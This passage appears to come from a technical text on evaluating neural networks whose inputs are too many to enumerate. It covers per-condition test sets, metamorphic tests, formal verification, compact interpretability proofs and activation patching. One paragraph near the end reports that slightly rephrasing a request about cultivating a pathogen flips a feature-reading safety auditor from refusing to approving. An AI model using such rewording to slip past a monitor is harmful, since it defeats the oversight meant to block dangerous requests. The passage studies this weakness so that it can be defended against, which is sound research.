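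The researchers conclude that the benefit comes partly from testing and revising one's own guesses. However, only the active version had the model write an analysis after every five queries. Written analysis clearly mattered, since GPT-4o scored 34.7 on the artificial languages when it could analyse the data freely before making queries, and 24.1 when it made queries without any analysis. Comparing the active and passive versions therefore doesn't separate the value of choosing examples from the value of thinking about them along the way.

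Queries also didn't help with every task. In a board game with hidden winning conditions, GPT-4o did no better with its own queries than with random examples. Each query required it to set up a board, propose a move and predict the result, which may have been too much to do at once. Another model, usually a version of GPT-4o, graded most of the answers. The main results come from systems released in 2024.

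A sorter that can choose which parcels get labeled may also choose only those that fit its current guess, just as many of Wason's participants tested only triples that fit theirs.

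## Checks for populations too large to enumerate

A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10⁸⁰ forms. Most are nonsense, but even if only ten words made sense at each position, 10²⁰ messages would remain. A model that labelled a million per second would need about three million years to label them all. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, enough for one handwritten digit, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶.

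When a population is too large to enumerate, an evaluator can test each condition of the rule separately, or change inputs when she knows how the change should affect the label. If she can see the network's internals, she can also try to prove what it does or inspect how it calculates its answers.

### A test set for each condition

In 1993, Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, made up a benefit for older people who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant has to meet six conditions:

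1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The patient is the applicant's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The applicant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is staying there, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

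Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated his experiment with modern software in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021). Their applicants have ages and distances from 0 to 100 and hold up to £10,000. This gives about 52 billion combinations, which would take 1,650 years to label at one per second. As in the original, each applicant also has 52 irrelevant numbers, which raise the number of combinations to about 10¹¹⁵.

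Only 0.27% of those combinations qualify, so a program that refused everyone would be right 99.7% of the time on a uniform random sample of them. The researchers therefore made half of their applicants eligible. For each of the others, they chose one condition to fail and filled in the remaining details at random, so these applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average. The test was still too easy, because Bench-Capon had shown that a program could classify 98.95% of such cases correctly using only four of the six conditions.

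An evaluator can test whether a network has learned a particular condition by building a set of applicants who all meet the other five, so that the right answer depends only on that condition. Steging and colleagues did this for the age and distance conditions. They also made a general test in which each refused applicant fails exactly one condition.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Refusals fail one condition | Age condition only | Distance condition only |
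|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 50,000, refusals fail one condition | over 99% | 98–99% | 98–99% | 97% |

The networks in the first row were right about nearly every ordinary applicant but did no better than chance on the distance condition. Twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little. Changing which applicants the networks trained on helped far more and hardly affected their accuracy on ordinary applicants. In the 1993 study, networks trained this way still switched to "eligible" at about age 45 for women and 50 for men. With 50,000 cases, the newer networks switched at the right ages.

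When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant numbers, the networks learned the age and distance conditions almost perfectly, even from ordinary cases, so these two conditions were not too hard for them. In the full problem, most refused applicants failed several conditions, so a network could usually refuse them without checking age or distance.

The warehouse manager can use the same method. To test one certificate, she takes foreign parcels that have the other four, in versions with and without the one being tested. Each set has 32 kinds of parcel, and the shortcut of inspecting every foreign parcel is right for only 16 of them.

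#### Sets that hide a missing condition

The manager would get a much more flattering result by testing the certificates together. A set with every combination of certificates contains all 512 foreign kinds, and the shortcut gives the right answer for 496 of them, or 96.9%.

Steging and colleagues tested networks on a real law, the Dutch rules on when a person must repair damage. Their version of the law has ten yes/no attributes, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of the cases were right on 97% to 98% of them. On a test set for one condition, whether the act is imputable to the person, they scored 91% to 94%. But the act is imputable in 112 of that set's 128 cases, so a network that ignored the condition would score 87.5%.

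According to the study, the networks with three hidden layers were wrong on 87.5% of the 16 non-imputable cases. But their accuracy of 91% implies at most 11 mistakes on average, or about two thirds of those cases. By either figure, they had mostly failed to learn the condition. To avoid being misled, an evaluator can balance the labels in each set or report the score for each label separately.

In *The XAI paradox*, Steging, Schomaker and Verheij report a larger contrast. They trained networks on pairs of artificial conditions, and the networks scored between 99.7% and 100% overall but only 15% to 31% on one condition of each pair. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the low-scoring condition in two of the pairs was parity, which half of all inputs satisfy. A network that is right in nearly every case where both conditions hold should score about 50% on the parity set. The two kinds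 of test may have differed in some unintended way, so the welfare-law results are better evidence.

#### What the sets leave out

Good scores on these sets show that a model responds to each condition when the others don't already determine the answer. The number of sets grows with the number of conditions rather than the size of the population, and the evaluator can apply the 3/n rule to a random sample from each set.

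A model can still pass without following the rule. Suppose the manager has a test set for each certificate, plus one for origin in which every parcel, domestic or foreign, lacks at least one certificate. None of these sets includes a domestic parcel with all five certificates, so the sorter that wrongly stops those parcels scores perfectly on every set.

The method also requires the evaluator to know the conditions, so it doesn't work for an unwritten rule such as an experienced inspector's.

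### Changes with a known effect on the label

An evaluator may not know the right label for an input but still know how a change to the input should affect the label. Marking a parcel "fragile" should not change its label. Removing one certificate from an exempt foreign parcel should change its label from "let through" to "inspect". A *metamorphic test* compares a model's answers before and after such a change.

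The parcels form 5,120 pairs that differ in a single attribute. The shortcut's results depend heavily on which pairs the manager tests:

| Attribute that changes | Pairs | Label should | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, fragility or another irrelevant property | 2,048 | stay | passes all |
| A certificate, where it makes no difference | 2,480 | stay | passes all |
| Origin, with all five certificates | 16 | stay | fails all |
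| Origin, with a certificate missing | 496 | flip | passes all |
| A certificate, on a foreign parcel with the other four | 80 | flip | fails all |

The shortcut passes 99.6% of the tests in which the label should stay the same. It fails all 80 tests in which a certificate decides the label, because it gives "inspect" both times.

A sorter that passed all 5,120 tests and labelled one parcel correctly would be right about the whole population, because any parcel can be turned into any other through a series of single changes. In a large population, the evaluator can test only some of the changes, and a bad model may pass those tests. For example, a sorter that lets everything through passes every test in which the label should stay the same. A sorter that inspects only foreign parcels with exactly one certificate missing passes all 80 tests in the bottom row, but it is wrong on the 416 kinds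 of foreign parcel that lack two or more.

#### Changes that should leave the label alone

Renaming the trains and cars in a logic puzzle is one such change, and it exposed answers that were only lists. Image classifiers face many others, such as blur, brightness and zoom, which can occur together. Three kinds of change with six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 combinations, or 916 if the order of the changes matters.

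In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by predicting some of the results. They define a model's robustness to a combination of changes as the share of inputs it still labels correctly after those changes. If a model keeps 90% accuracy after one change and 80% after another, and the two act independently, it should keep 72% after both. Changes often interact, so they test single changes and pairs, then train a second model on those results to predict robustness to three or four changes. In five image and language tasks, their estimates of average robustness were off by less than 7%, and they ran the classifiers 60% to 80% less often.

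Testing only one or two changes at a time saves work, but the results are a reliable guide to larger combinations only if three or four changes interact in similar ways. If a model fails only when an image is blurred, dark and rotated at once, testing pairs won't reveal the failure. An evaluator who worries about rare failures has to test at least some of the larger combinations. She also has to check that the label is still correct, because enough blur can make a digit unreadable to anyone.

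With text, it is harder to be sure that an edit doesn't change the right answer. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in each sentence with a synonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The language model GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since a listed synonym doesn't always fit the sentence and can make a different next word correct.

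#### Changes that should alter the answer

De Silva and colleagues made this kind of change by reversing the conditions in maintenance questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually kept its old answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried the idea on two models whose training they controlled.

Two copies of a small language model were trained to turn English requests into database queries. A request might ask for the "url" when the database column is named "website". The correct name appears in the *schema*, a description of the database's tables and columns. Only one copy saw the schema during training.

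The researchers then took 100 requests and replaced the correct column name in the schema with another word. A model that uses the schema should become less likely to write the original name. The original name's *logit*, the model's raw score for a word, fell relative to the replacement's by an average of 1.88 in the copy trained with schemas and 0.65 in the other copy. These drops correspond to dividing the odds of the original name over the replacement by about 6.6 and 1.9.

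The copy trained with schemas was clearly more sensitive to them. But a lower preference for one word doesn't necessarily change the answer, so these averages don't show how often either model wrote a different query. For a label-flipping test, an evaluator should also report the share of answers that changed.

### Proofs about every input in a region

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For neural networks, it usually works by calculating with a whole set of inputs at once. Suppose a sorter starts with 10 points for a foreign parcel and 0 for a domestic one, subtracts 2 points for each certificate, and inspects parcels that end up with more than 1 point. Three calculations cover the population:

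1. A domestic parcel has between 0 and 5 certificates, so its total is between −10 and 0. The sorter lets all 512 domestic kinds through.
2. A foreign parcel with a certificate missing has between 0 and 4 certificates, so its total is between 2 and 10. The sorter inspects all 496 of these kinds.
3. A foreign parcel with all five certificates has a total of 0. The sorter lets all 16 of these kinds through.

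The sorter therefore follows the intended rule on every kind of parcel, and proving this didn't require collecting 1,024 labels. The proof uses the sorter's internal numbers, so the limit that Wu, Sima and Szpankowski proved for testing from the outside doesn't apply.

A verifier handles a larger network layer by layer. It starts with the range of possible inputs, calculates a range certain to contain the first layer's outputs, and passes that range to the next layer. The ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, if two units always carry the same value, between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges has to allow for anything from −1 to 1. It may therefore fail to prove a true claim, although a correct verifier never proves a false one.

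The same approach can cover many sentences. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For each word in a sentence, Ladner and Althoff find the smallest convex region that contains all its synonyms. Combining these regions gives a set that includes every sentence made by swapping synonyms. With ten words and five choices for each, that is nearly ten million sentences. Current verifiers can't carry such a set through a complete language model, so Ladner and Althoff work on one layer at a time.

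A successful proof covers every input in the region, but only for the property that the evaluator wrote down. Most work on verifying networks has dealt with *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the answer. The parcel shortcut is perfectly robust to changes in weight or fragility, so to rule it out, the manager has to state the exemption and prove that the sorter follows it. The intended rule for stars and moons can't be stated this way, because nobody has a formula for which pixels make a star.

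#### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Evaluators can also prove a minimum accuracy for a whole population. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tests whether understanding how a network works can make such a proof shorter than running the model on every input. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list of four, each from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, few enough to run the models on all of them for comparison.

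They first worked out the networks' method. A network gives larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copies the numbers it attends to. Its answer therefore depends on a weighted mixture of the numbers in the list, in which the largest usually dominates.

This makes many lists redundant. Take 12, 7, 50, 30. If the network still answers 50 when the other numbers are all 12s and 30s, and when they are all 7s and 30s, then a mixture of 12 and 7 can't mislead it either. The researchers could therefore check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. (The last number needs separate treatment because the network produces its answer at that position.)

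Assuming the worst about each part of the network separately, instead of checking combinations, shortened the proof further. This can combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, one part may perform worst on lists whose largest number is 10 and another on lists whose largest number is 40, but no list has both as its largest number. A correction moves the average effect of the second part into the calculation for the first, so the worst-case assumption applies only to the variation around that average.

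| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about separate parts, with the correction | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first but is much less exact. An average network is wrong on about 13,000 lists, and the second proof leaves nearly 790,000 without a guarantee. A random sample of 10,000 lists would estimate the accuracy more closely, though with statistical confidence instead of certainty.

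A proof that a sorter is right on at least 95.3% of parcels would not rule out the shortcut, because the shortcut is right on 98.4%.

#### Why the proofs don't yet scale

The researchers' explanation left out many small effects that looked like noise. When it isn't known how these effects combine, a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all push the answer in the wrong direction. In one calculation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

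*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks trained on operations similar to modular addition. It found that a fuller explanation of how the networks work led to proofs that were shorter and guaranteed higher accuracy than proofs based on earlier explanations.

Until recently, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one from a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the activity of many layers with a single set of features. The proof limits the error at each layer by

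(error limit at the previous layer) × K + (new error at this layer)

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 at every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers. The method gives useful limits for a single layer of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs work, has since published a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 adjustable values for researchers to explain. In *AlgZoo*, ARC suggests that understanding models with a few hundred values probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions, and it does not consider the field close to that point.

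### Inspecting the computation

An evaluator who can't prove what a model does may still be able to check whether it uses the right information. Habibi and colleagues propose writing down rules that any correct method must follow inside the network, then scoring the model against them on each example. Their proposal is meant for tasks with a definite method, such as looking up a name, rather than open-ended writing.

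For the database task, they compare a request that has the right column name in the schema with a copy that has a wrong one. There are three rules:

1. Swapping the name must change the model's preference between the two words by at least 0.4 logits.
2. The effect must come from an identifiable place. The researchers save the network's activity from the run with the right name, then repeat the run with the wrong name and paste in the saved activity at that word, one layer at a time. At least one layer must restore 90% of the preference.
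3. The layer that most often works for the other examples must also work for this one.

Pasting in activity from another run is called *activation patching*. An example passes only if it meets all three rules.

The copy trained with schemas passed the internal checks on 76 of 100 examples, and the copy trained without them passed on 59, a gap of 17 points. The gap in ordinary accuracy was smaller. The first copy got 99.1% of table and column names right when given a schema, and the second got 93.5% right without seeing one. Habibi and colleagues conclude that internal checks separate the models better than accuracy does.

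Their other results don't support that conclusion. The table below gives the share of queries that each copy got exactly right.

| Copy | Schema in the test prompt | No schema in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with schemas | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained without schemas | 10.4% | 72.1% |

The gap between the copies is 22 points when each gets the kind of prompt it trained on, and 84 points when both get a schema. Part of the 84-point gap may come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than from not using the schema, but an evaluator could have seen that the copies behaved very differently without looking inside either one.

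The 59 passes are the more serious problem because the second copy never saw a schema in training and had no chance to learn to use one for this task, yet it passed most of the checks. This is partly because the first rule counts a change in either direction, so an example can meet it even if the wrong name makes the model prefer the right one more strongly. The gap was widest, at 35 points, when the swapped words were related in meaning but had never been column names in training. For unrelated words, it was 5 to 10 points.

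Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating on models whose methods are already known. They also warn that patching can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own, which might restore the right answer through an unrelated mechanism.

#### Unit tests for concepts

An earlier set of internal checks shows how a network can contain the right information without using it. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, gave five image networks pictures from 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax". Each class combined a shape, a layout and a clean or fuzzy outline. There were four tests:

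1. **Grounding:** the network's label should change correctly when one of these features changes and everything else in the picture stays the same.
2. **Types:** a simple classifier that detects a feature from the network's activity in some classes should also detect it in others.
3. **Modularity:** removing one feature from that activity should leave the others detectable.
4. **Causation:** after the removal, the network should no longer be able to use that feature to choose a label.

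The networks largely passed the first three tests. They got about 98% of the labels right in the first, although accuracy fell when colour had been a strong clue to the class in training. All five networks failed the fourth test. For example, after the researchers removed layout, the networks could still distinguish classes that differed only in layout far more often than expected by chance.

So the networks relied at least partly on something other than the information the simple classifier had found. Lovering and Pavlick point out that their tool might be at fault instead, because it removed only patterns that a straight dividing line can detect, and the main results come from removing just one such pattern. Removing more patterns damaged all the features together.

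#### When the explanation describes another network

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers rarely read its activity directly. They usually train a replacement network to imitate part of the model. The replacement's units are called *features*. Only a few are active at once, and each gets a label such as "pathogen". An explanation based on those labels is accurate for the model only to the extent that the replacement imitates it.

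Ladner and Althoff show how reading the most active features can mislead. For a sentence about cultivating a pathogen, these features concerned pathogens, and a safety auditor reading them would have refused the request. After a slight rephrasing, the most active features concerned workplace culture, and the auditor would have approved the request.

One study measured this problem in five model families by comparing the 20 most active features before and after each change in wording. The score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. When one word was swapped for a synonym, the average score across layers was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the average fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. A score of 0.13 means that fewer than five of the 20 features stayed the same.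 The model's own processing can also change with the wording, so not all of the difference comes from the replacement.

They address this problem by verifying the replacement. They prove a limit on how far its output can be from that of the layer it imitates, across a whole region of possible activity around a sentence. Training the replacement to be easier to verify reduced this limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could prove only that two or three of the top 20 features would remain. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, which often changed its predictions when a synonym replaced a single word. The region is built from the activity that the rephrased sentences produced at one layer, and the proof covers only that layer, so it doesn't follow a sentence through the whole model.

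A replacement may also leave out much of the computation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* examined a story-writing model in which the crosscoder's features preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13% of the last layer's. A rule check on those features could pass without examining most of what the last layer does.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method behind compact proofs, in which a program takes the network and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation omits, so an explanation that covers only part of the computation tends to give a weak guarantee.
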